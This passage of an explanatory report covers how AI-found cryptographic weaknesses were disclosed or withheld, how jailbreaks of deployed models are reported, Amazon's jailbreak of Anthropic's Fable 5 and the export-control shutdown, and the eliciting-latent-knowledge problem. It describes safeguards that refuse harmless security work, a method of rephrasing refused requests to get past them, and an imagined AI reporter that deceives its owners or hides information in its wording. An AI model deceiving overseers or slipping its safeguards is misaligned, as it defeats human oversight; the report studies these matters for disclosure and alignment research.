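The new attack is faster only in the last row, where n is 32 times as large as in ML-KEM. Even these figures probably overstate the attack's speed. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) says that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Both standards also keep n at 256 and raise k for stronger versions, so they never reach the sizes at which the attack is faster.

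Anthropic also reported that it had found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the extra structure. The review group counted this as meaningful evidence in favor of unstructured lattices. It asked AI companies to report such failures routinely, along with what they tried and how much effort they spent, because a failed search is weak evidence unless others know how thorough it was.

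### Why Anthropic could publish

ML-KEM is already widely used. Chrome, Safari and OpenSSH support it, and the messaging services Signal and iMessage have built it into their protocols. The custom for deployed systems called for Anthropic to warn people privately first, and it did so briefly. On 16 November it sent the results to several cryptographers who then assessed them as members of the review group, a new panel of 21 experts according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Anthropic also told the US government before publishing.

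The group concluded that the attack falls far short of compromising either standard. It advised everyone to continue moving to quantum-resistant schemes, because a quantum computer could break the older ones with far fewer resources. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed the work and remained confident in its standards. Anthropic still ranked both standards among the strongest public-key schemes available, but said the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

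Unlike seven-round AES, these schemes are in use, but publishing the lattice attack was safe because nobody can run it. There was no patch to wait for, and a longer embargo would have kept a useful warning from organisations that are choosing their new cryptography now. The review group advised them to pick the highest security level they can support, combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, and design systems in which one scheme can be swapped for another. It also urged NIST to standardise more varied alternatives, even if they are somewhat less efficient.

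The case against publishing is that the group expects others to improve the attack soon, and a hostile government can build on the papers as easily as a university can. But that government would also need a large quantum computer, and defenders have years to respond if the attack improves. Ryan advised engineers already using ML-KEM to do nothing, because they were more likely to expose data by making a mistake while rushing to replace keys.

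Rumours about the private review spread before it ended. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, recounts that on 26 November *Nature* published speculation about a devastating breakthrough. A cryptic tweet then pointed readers to the review group's new website, which listed eminent cryptographers and promised a statement. Many people took the panel's existence as a sign of catastrophe. Knodel thinks they should have waited for the disclosure. But they couldn't have known that the result was harmless, and the papers at least addressed the rumours within days.

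### Two notices on the same day

On 2 December the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". In the text published by the NSA, the agencies judged that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography".

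The NSA's own press release that day was more alarming. The agency said that the discoveries, alongside existing concerns about quantum computing, present "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). It told the owners of national security systems, which hold classified information, to immediately speed up their move to quantum-resistant cryptography.

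Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agency also published technical guidance, in which it told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies. It suggested larger versions of established methods as a stopgap, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys. It did not say that any of the listed methods had been broken.

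The two notices don't contradict each other. Classified information may have to stay secret for decades, and adversaries are already recording encrypted traffic, so the information's owners have reason to hurry even if nobody can read that traffic this year. The joint statement ruled out only an "immediate and widespread" threat, which leaves open an immediate threat to a few targets. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, went further and said there was no immediate threat. The centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms other than the new standards, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

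The public reaction was closer to the tone of the press release. Bitcoin fell sharply, and Google and the software community Mozilla accelerated their own plans, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed and that people should not ignore the warning. He later softened this, advising people to follow the NSA's guidelines, as Shostack notes in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (2026).

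### What the companies stated and what they withheld

OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed on 5 December that the agencies had been referring to their findings. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They do not affect NIST's quantum-resistant standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers, and pose no immediate threat to the public. Both companies had promptly reported them to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

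The two companies also said they were moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and critical systems sooner. This may be better evidence than any of the official statements, because the companies know the details and have decided to move before the deadlines set for federal agencies. An executive order from June gives those agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, and until 2031 for signatures.

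The companies withheld their methods, the exact dates of the discoveries, and the names of the affected algorithms and the models. They also did not say whether they had both found the same weakness. The dates would help outsiders judge how long the secret might last. If the two companies found the same flaw a few weeks apart, a third could find it soon, and if they found different flaws, there may be more to find.

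### Guesses about the algorithms

Neither the agencies nor the companies seem to have named the affected algorithms by 8 December. On 7 December, the New York Times identified elliptic-curve cryptography as an area of concern, according to *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026). Wang had also identified elliptic curves, but there is still no official confirmation.

The most detailed guess comes from Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library of the programming language Go. His *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) appeared on the day of the NSA's warning. He inferred from the agency's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He thought RSA and a larger curve, P-384, might still serve as a stopgap. His reading is reasonable, but the NSA had not approved any of the listed methods for national security systems,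 so it could have produced much the same list just by enforcing its old rules.

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several other hints. Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, was broken, but he noted that cryptographers use "broken" more broadly than most people do. Even after such a break, a practical attack could be far out of reach, as with HAWK-512. Prince advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the notices and called the matter a strategic priority, not an emergency.

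Soghoian says Valsorda also suspects the attack may run on ordinary computers. That would make it far more urgent than Google's attack on elliptic curves, which needs a quantum computer. The NSA mentioned the discoveries "alongside" its concerns about quantum computing, which fits Valsorda's suspicion but doesn't prove it.

### How this differs from coordinated disclosure

| | Usual coordinated disclosure | Lattice papers | Withheld findings |
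|---|---|---|---|
| Who hears first | Whoever can fix the flaw | Cryptographers and the US government | The US government |
| Publication date | Fixed in advance, often after 90 days | Two weeks after the cryptographers received the results | None announced |
| Who can check the claim | The vendor, then everyone | Everyone | People with access to the findings |
| What users can do | Install a fix | Keep using the standards | Migrate without knowing what is weak |

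The US government can set deadlines for its own systems and suppliers, though it can't replace the cryptography in every browser and payment terminal. NIST can also retire old standards, and says it will soon publish a faster timetable for doing so. But the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it could have a use for an unpublished attack. Castro (2026) recalls in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that the agency secretly influenced a NIST standard for generating keys, which NIST withdrew after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures. Nothing public shows that the NSA is exploiting the new findings or already knew of them. Still, other countries and many Americans have reason to want a second opinion because of the agency's history.

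So far, the closest thing to an independent check is Britain's confirmation, which came from an agency that the NSA had briefed. Soghoian understands that the outside experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy. He wants the government to brief more cryptographers and let them speak, and he wants NIST to speak for the government instead of the NSA. The lattice papers show how that could work, since the review group could publish a verdict in its own words. A similar panel for the withheld findings could at least say which systems need replacing first.

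The companies might also be able to prove their claim without revealing the method. If the weakness concerns elliptic curves, they could recover the secret number for a public key on a curve too small for real use but too large for any published attack. This would work like the HAWK-256 challenge, with the method kept private. It would also confirm to others that elliptic curves are the place to look, which may be why the companies haven't done it.

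As with Google's attack, users can act without the details. They can adopt ML-KEM first, to protect messages that someone may be recording, and then replace their signatures. Valsorda thinks signatures have also become urgent, though people had expected to leave them until later. But a large organisation can't replace everything at once, and without knowing whether RSA is affected, it can't tell whether to start with its RSA or elliptic-curve systems. Soghoian fears that a rushed upgrade, without the years of planning and testing that preceded the year 2000, could take down important systems.

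In the hybrids that AWS and others adopted, the elliptic-curve exchange was supposed to be the dependable part. If elliptic curves are weak, these connections are still safe but depend mainly on ML-KEM, which uses the structured lattices that Anthropic had just said it trusted less.

### The case for secrecy

The best reason to withhold the method is that nobody can repair the affected cryptography quickly. RapidSSL could stop using MD5 within a day, but replacing a primitive used throughout the internet takes years. Publishing the attack would help criminals and every intelligence service throughout that time. If the attack runs on ordinary computers, some of them might be able to use it at once.

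Publication would also expose messages already recorded, which no upgrade can protect. Even an attack that requires too much computation today could require less once thousands of researchers and their AI systems start improving it, as happened with Google's circuits.

This secret may also last longer than Google's 63 days, because the new findings came from unreleased models, and few organisations have comparable ones. Some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, according to one of Reuters' sources, but a rival with an equally good model would still have to look in the right place.

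Theft is a more direct danger. *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk* (Alspach, 2026) cites an Axios report that US officials' main concerns include China stealing the research. Large embargoes tend to leak because many people have access to the secret, so smaller teams and stricter vetting would also reduce the risk of theft.

These arguments support hiding the method for now, but they don't explain why there is no plan to publish it. Even the two companies' own migration could take until the end of June 2027, nearly seven months after their statement, and most organisations will be slower. The companies could commit to reviewing the secrecy every few months, and to publishing the method if someone else finds the attack or starts using it.

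Withholding the names of the algorithms is harder to judge. If the names were official, attackers would know that a search was worth their time. But experts can already make a plausible guess from the NSA's guidance, while an ordinary company may not know how to interpret it. Withholding the names therefore seems to hamper inexperienced defenders more than skilled attackers.

### Proposed limits on research

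Reuters reported on 6 December, citing two unnamed sources, that the NSA was considering rules for AI companies. People doing sensitive cryptographic work would need security clearances, commercial users would face limits on finding weaknesses with AI, and the agency would see significant results first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

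According to the same sources, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI-powered research on cryptography at the NSA's request. Anthropic had been waiting since October, and Google had practically stopped in November. The NSA has since denied that it wants to slow technological progress. According to Grubbs, it said on 8 December that it was working with the companies to protect their research and staff from foreign spies.

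Some industry leaders favour a strong government role. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called encryption "a little bit of special case" and said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, suggested reserving some dangerous capabilities, including breaking encryption, for government institutions and national laboratories.

Anthropic has also changed its usage policy, which now forbids customers from using Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography or to solve the mathematical problems it relies on. The company expects its new safeguards to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models, but admits that they may block legitimate work, including the design of new cryptography and some number theory. Cryptographers probably make up a tiny share of Claude's users, so the safeguards could still affect many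 of their sessions.

A sensible argument for such limits is that hiding an attack achieves little if the company also sells a model that can rediscover it in an afternoon. Criminals who could never build a frontier model can rent one. Limiting customers therefore addresses a different danger from pausing the company's own research, and the case for one doesn't automatically support the other.

### The reply, and Goldwasser's argument

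Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, supports coordination with security agencies and accepts that a threatening discovery may need to stay private while people assess it and prepare a response (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). But she argues that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories. She also points out that much of the strength of modern cryptography comes from decades of open attempts to break it. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field's freedom to continue, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

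OpenAI and Anthropic cited her in their joint statement to defend testing their models on cryptography, even though both had reportedly paused such research. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that prominent companies and independent experts think controls would harm national security. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", and expects foreign companies to do the research that Americans can't.

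Luo's attack on HAWK partly supports this, as do the separate discoveries at OpenAI and Anthropic. But Goldwasser's argument shows only that a pause won't stop a capable rival. It could still delay one that learns partly by stealing or copying American work, because there would be less to take. The question is whether a pause delays rivals longer than it delays defenders. If China's models really are 90 days behind, Anthropic's pause of nearly two months has already used up about two-thirds of the lead.

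Castro and Grubbs worry more about who would be left to check the government's work. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device for which government agencies would hold spare keys. Matt Blaze, an independent computer scientist, found a serious flaw in it, and the administration eventually dropped the plan. Grubbs, an academic cryptographer, fears that university researchers will lose access to the best tools for such work while large companies negotiate exceptions. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers might even have their own results classified and lose the right to read them.

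Anthropic had said in July that academia should help decide how to handle such attacks, but so far government and industry have made most of the decisions. Academic cryptographers had asked for nearly the opposite of a pause, with the review group urging AI companies to work with them on testing both today's cryptography and its possible replacements.

That testing is the strongest reason to limit any pause. The NSA wants organisations to move to ML-KEM and ML-DSA as fast as possible, and Anthropic's lattice papers are the best recent evidence of how well those standards hold up against AI. If the companies stop looking, a practical attack on structured lattices might not be found until most of the internet relies on them.

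## Jailbreaks of AI models in use

Anthropic and OpenAI, which withheld their cryptographic findings in December 2026, also receive reports of flaws in their own products. Some describe jailbreaks, inputs or methods that make an AI model do what its safeguards should prevent, such as helping with a cyberattack. A jailbreak of a model with millions of users resembles an attack on deployed cryptography, because someone could do harm with it today. By that reasoning, a tester should warn the developer privately and agree on a later publication date. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLARE-AI* that many people instead post jailbreaks on social media. Developers also often exclude jailbreaks from the flaws they promise to deal with.

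### What the developers will accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. In 2025, 36% of the companies had no public channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% had a policy that mentioned AI flaws. Those policies mentioned jailbreaks 11 times, and only three companies accepted reports of them. Companies more often accepted reports of prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that someone else's AI model will read. They accepted these reports in 10 of 14 mentions, and reports of flaws that expose one customer's data to another in every mention.

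Google said it excluded jailbreaks because a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who carries it out, and because preventing all of them may be impossible. OpenAI excluded some problems because they "cannot be fixed directly".

Google's first reason suggests that jailbreaks differ from attacks on cryptography in whom they harm. When someone breaks a Wi-Fi protocol or a car key, the victims are the product's users, and they want a fix. With a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the victims may be people who have never used the product. They can't protect themselves by switching off a feature or changing suppliers. This weakens one of the main arguments for publishing jailbreaks early, that people need to know about a danger in order to avoid it. Ordinary customers also have less reason to demand a fix. Prompt injection does harm the user, which may be why companies accept reports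 of it more readily.

The largest developers have reporting channels. Anthropic and OpenAI take security reports through HackerOne and Bugcrowd, companies that run bug bounties (programmes that pay for reports of flaws), and Google runs its own. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that all three developers allow some form of public disclosure. But testers can't always tell in advance what they may publish. Piao and colleagues found that only 56% of the policies that mention AI include any guidance on disclosure, and ten companies run private programmes whose scope only invited researchers can see.

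Most of the forms also don't ask whether the tester has already published the flaw or is about to, which matters for an embargo. Companies and coordinators told Longpre's team that they need to know this because it affects which reports they handle first. Only Google and the coordinator CERT/CC asked for this information.

### One flaw in several companies' models

The same jailbreak may work on models from several companies. AI researchers who had found such flaws repeatedly asked Longpre and colleagues where to report them, and the answer was often to fill in a separate form for each company. The shortest of the 12 forms had seven fields and the longest 53. Developers do not pass reports on by default, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that they share them with competitors. If a tester writes to only one company, the others may never learn about the flaw.

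Even if a tester notifies every affected company, the companies may not fix the weakness. Piao and colleagues describe an earlier team that reported a weakness in several companies' language-processing models. The team received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time.

CERT/CC notified dozens of vendors about KRACK on the researcher's behalf. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which centres would sort reports by subject. Meta, for example, could subscribe to every report tagged with the name of one of its Llama models. Longpre and colleagues have built FLARE-AI, a form that requires six answers and can send one report to any developers, coordinators and public databases the tester chooses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, would also be a suitable place to exchange reports.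 One of its staff was among the 49 experts Longpre and colleagues consulted.

Each additional party told about a jailbreak makes a leak more likely, which was also a drawback of KRACK's long list of recipients. A central collection of unfixed jailbreaks would also attract thieves, a risk FLARE-AI reduces by not keeping copies of reports. The risk of leaks is harder to avoid, but only a few companies run the most capable models, so a tester could warn them all while telling far fewer parties than CERT/CC did.

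### Protection for testers

Testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, which the developer's terms of use may forbid. Longpre and colleagues therefore call for safe harbour, a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who test its products in good faith. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* makes the same recommendation. Testers have reason to want this promise in writing, since Volkswagen obtained an injunction against the researchers who broke the cryptography in its car keys.

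Piao and colleagues report that about two-thirds of the policies that mention AI contain a safe-harbour clause, compared with 18% of the others. Only about 54 of the 264 companies offered such a clause, since many have no policy. The clauses vary, and each covers only one company's products, so someone testing the same jailbreak on models from five companies needs protection from each.

A company can't exempt testers from criminal law. If an image generator produces sexual images of children, even keeping the evidence may be a crime, so a tester can't simply attach it to a report. Few existing reporting systems warn testers about this. FLARE-AI starts with a question about such material and, if the report involves any, directs the tester to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report.

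### Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, a partner and one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to make Fable do security work it normally refused.

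Amazon promptly notified Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*. The exact date is uncertain, and so is Amazon's reason for running the tests, as Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, notes. One unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. The later events are clearer from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026):

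| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department bars all foreign nationals from using them |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Anthropic switches both models off for everyone |
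| 14 June | Katie Moussouris publishes an account of Amazon's report |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls, and Anthropic describes its fix |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

The order was an export control that covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in public use, according to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*.

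The two sides disagree about what happened before the order. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company got a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, said there would have been no order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. These accounts are partly compatible, since officials may have spent hours pressing Anthropic to act without giving it evidence that it found convincing.

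Amazon followed the custom for deployed systems by telling the developer, and a private warning to a government can also be reasonable. But nobody had agreed on a deadline or on what would count as a fix. Jassy spoke to Bessent two days after the release, so Anthropic had at most two days to work on the problem before the government heard about it. Project Zero gives vendors seven days even when attackers are already exploiting a flaw.

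Evidence of real attacks would have justified such haste. Nolan cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

Amazon's report may have been only part of the reason for the order. At least five other companies called officials that week with concerns about the model, according to Axios. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Anthropic had upset security officials by giving an earlier Mythos model to more organisations than the government had approved.

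### Was it a jailbreak?

Before the order, Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws. She wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read it. According to her article *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used code with flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts for testing the repairs.

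Moussouris said this was "not a guardrail bypass". Defenders have to find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and in her view helping with that work is the most valuable thing an AI model can do for them. She compared the order to the US export controls on encryption in the 1990s. Protesters had mocked those controls by printing encryption code on T-shirts labelled as munitions, and she proposed a new shirt with "fix this code" on the front.

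Kahn replies that the model had to find the flaws to fix them, so an attacker could use its answers too. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the order, mentioned only the discovery of minor, previously known flaws. On 30 June the company added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which strengthens Kahn's objection.

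The test scripts Moussouris wrote of may have been the same code. A test often has to trigger the flaw in the old version to show that a repair works, so a test and a demonstration of an attack can be almost the same program. This makes it hard to write a safeguard that allows one and blocks the other.

The jailbreak seems to have given attackers very little that they couldn't get from other models. Anthropic tried the exploit task on eight others from three companies, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All eight produced the same demonstration, and the government's order affected none of them.

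I think this was a jailbreak in the usual sense of the word, though a minor one. Fable refused a task when the researchers asked one way and did much of it when they asked another way. Anthropic says its safeguards block some harmless security work as a precaution and that the method got past them. But Moussouris was right about the more important question of whether the method gave attackers anything they couldn't easily get elsewhere.

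The public could not check either side's account. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, but Moussouris says that colleagues who signed had not yet read the report. She had read it only because Anthropic chose to show it to her, and the government published no evidence. Amazon or Anthropic could have released a version without the exact inputs or the exploit code. Readers could have seen what Fable did and how other models compared. The risk would have been small because the flaws in the code were either public or invented for the test.

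### How the fix worked and what it cost

Anthropic repaired Fable by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks what users ask and what the model answers. The classifier blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the government lifted the export controls after a review by the Commerce Department.

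Anthropic could make this change for every Fable user at once, without anyone installing anything, because the model runs on servers that the company controls or that its partners manage. Flaws in Wi-Fi routers are much harder to fix because owners may never update their routers, and nobody could update the faulty key generator in many smartcards with Infineon chips.

But the fix is much less complete than the one for KRACK, which closed a single well-defined hole. A classifier has to screen requests that people can phrase in many ways, so blocking one method may leave others open. When Anthropic launched Fable, it said that it is probably impossible to make any AI model immune to jailbreaks. The company tries to make jailbreaks narrow or hard to find, and it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to detect and study misuse.

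The fix also makes Fable refuse more harmless requests from people writing and debugging code. Cryptographic patches rarely have this kind of side effect. A patched phone, for example, connects to Wi-Fi just as before. Anthropic hasn't said how many more requests Fable refuses, but the number could be large. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of every million debugging requests come from attackers using the method. If the classifier blocks 99 of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the other requests, it stops about 10,000 harmless requests, or roughly 100 for each attack it blocks.

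Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying to fix it would make the model worse for defenders. The first prediction was too strong if Anthropic's figure of 99% is right, though attackers may find another way to ask. The second was correct, and in a later post Moussouris complained about "trigger-happy guardrails" that hinder defenders while their adversaries keep working.

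### Copies that nobody can recall

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. Its developer can add safeguards to the next version but can't change or withdraw the copies people already have. The table compares open-weight models with hosted ones and with two of the cryptographic cases.

| Product | Can the maker change copies in use? | What does a fix achieve? |
|---|---|---|
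| Hosted AI model | Yes, for all users at once | Blocks the reported method, perhaps not others |
| Downloaded open-weight model | No | Protects only later versions |
| Wi-Fi device (KRACK) | Yes, if the owner installs the update | Closes the flaw |
| Infineon chip (ROCA) | In some products, but not in many smartcards | Owners can replace weak keys with sound ones |

An embargo on a jailbreak of an open-weight model therefore resembles the two-year delay over the Megamos chip, since it can only postpone misuse. The delay helps even less for an AI model than for a car, because cars with weak keys are eventually scrapped, while an attacker can keep an old copy of a model for as long as it is useful. Someone who has the model's weights can also retrain it to drop its safeguards, so a published jailbreak may add little to what they can already do.

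Fixing a jailbreak in a hosted model protects hardly anyone if a model that is free to download already does the same thing without one. Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable and Mythos within months.

### A scale for severity

The argument over Fable might have been shorter if Anthropic and the government had agreed beforehand how to judge a jailbreak. Software companies have a common scale for rating security flaws, but AI companies had none for jailbreaks. In July Anthropic published a draft scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores a jailbreak on four things:

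- how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could learn of it

The total places the jailbreak on one of five levels, from informational to critical. A jailbreak that scores zero on the first question goes straight to the lowest level. Amazon's method would probably end up there, since so many other models could do the same work. Anthropic drafted these rules just after the order had kept Fable offline for nearly three weeks, so it had an obvious interest in that result. But comparing a jailbreak with what attackers already have is sensible, and Amazon's involvement in the scale provides some check on Anthropic's interest.

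Under the draft, a public jailbreak gets the highest score on the fourth question, and one that a trusted tester keeps confidential gets zero. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity, even though the model hasn't changed. Anthropic can also raise the final level for jailbreaks that have no quick fix, which would strengthen the case for keeping those in particular secret.

Severity can also fall over time. Anthropic gives the example of a model that someone tricks into finding Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. The result would have been dangerous then, but every security scanner can now detect Log4Shell, so the same answer from the same model would score zero for severity. This suggests that an embargo can end once ordinary models can do what the jailbreak unlocked, because secrecy then no longer protects anyone.

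### Whether to publish the details

The strongest reason to publish a jailbreak is that it puts pressure on the developer. Many companies' reporting policies exclude jailbreaks, so a private report may get no reward or reply. Publication also lets other developers test their models and researchers study why a safeguard failed.

The main argument against immediate publication is that a jailbreak can be very easy to copy. The team that forged a certification authority in 2008 thought experts would need at least a month to repeat its work, whereas someone who reads a jailbreak that works on the first try could use it the same day. Some of the affected models may never be fixed, and the people at risk can do little to protect themselves even if they are warned.

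Testers can often get most of the benefits of publishing a jailbreak without releasing the exact inputs. They can name the model, describe the kind of harm, report how often the method worked and say when the developer heard about it. Like Project Zero's early notices about software flaws, such an announcement gives attackers little help, since AI developers openly say that jailbreaks exist.

For a hosted model, the full details could follow once the developer has a fix and other companies have had time to test their own models. The inputs should stay private for longer if they unlock a dangerous capability that other models lack and nobody knows how to block. Thirty days would have been enough for Fable, because Anthropic had its new classifier ready within 18 days of the order. But Fable was offline throughout that time, which gave Anthropic a stronger reason to hurry than most developers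 will have.

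## Critiques of untested alignment proposals

Jailbreaks work on models that people already use, but researchers also look for flaws in alignment proposals before anyone relies on them. An alignment proposal is a suggested method for making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Researchers usually publish their objections at once, as cryptographers do with attacks on candidate schemes, often in a blog post or a comment under the proposal. But an objection to an alignment proposal is usually harder to check than a break of a cipher, and it can be hard to tell when a proposal has come into use.

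### A vault that can fool its owner

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group whose only members at the time were Christiano and Xu. The report describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI includes a predictor, which forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions. People approve the plans whose forecast looks good.

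Some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture, and the video predicted for them would also look fine. The predictor must somehow represent the tampering to forecast that video correctly. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting the AI to report such facts.

The obvious method is to add a "reporter" that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train it on simple cases they fully understand and hope its answers stay honest in cases they don't.

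This training could produce either of two reporters. One translates the predictor's calculations into plain language. The other, the "human simulator", reports what a person watching the video would believe. Both answer the simple cases perfectly, so their training scores are identical. Their answers differ only when the tampering would fool a person, which is when the owner needs the reporter.

ARC finds such counterexamples by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which the method might produce a dishonest reporter. The builder can reply that the situation is impossible, or that the method would produce an honest reporter. If neither reply works, the builder needs a new method. To win, the breaker has to argue that the AI understands the question and knows the answer, but gives one that is plainly wrong.

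A critique can use an unlikely situation to show how a proposal fails. Christiano and colleagues chose this strict standard because they fear a method that works on today's AI could fail soon after AI surpasses people at key tasks, leaving too little time to invent another.

### Prizes for failing in a new way

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for new methods of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a method could win without working, as long as it survived every counterexample already published. If several people submitted similar ideas, ARC could publish the idea with a counterexample, which later entries also had to survive. Similarly, designers of a new cipher have to show that it resists the known attacks.

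Sam Marks won a prize for proposing to penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state has barely changed. Suppose a robber puts a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the untouched room. The robber tries this ten times, faster each time, and on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames, so the camera doesn't record it going up. An honest reporter gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator reports a theft the first nine times and then reports that the diamond is safe.

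ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes the stored text but reverses its meaning. The honest reporter's answers then change sharply, so it may be penalized more than the human simulator.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals. ARC gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that eight people shared $70,000 in the first round. Most entries explored ideas ARC had already considered, so publishing more of its own failed attempts beforehand might have saved entrants some work.

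Cryptographers grade an attack by how much computation it needs, while ARC graded counterexamples by how pessimistic an assumption they needed. For example, several people proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers help a second AI with some task. A reporter could cheat by hiding useful information in its choice of words. ARC thought this would almost always be possible, so proposals that it defeated got only honourable mentions. Other entrants limited the possible answers and checked them for consistency. A reporter could defeat these proposals only by hiding information in plausible answers to questions that people couldn't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. ARC considered it substantially more pessimistic to assume that a reporter could do this, so it gave those proposals prizes.

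Two experts who use the same model of computation can calculate how much computation an attack on HAWK needs and get roughly the same answer, but they have no similar way to calculate how pessimistic an assumption is. ARC admitted to making "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

### Debate and the flaw nobody can find

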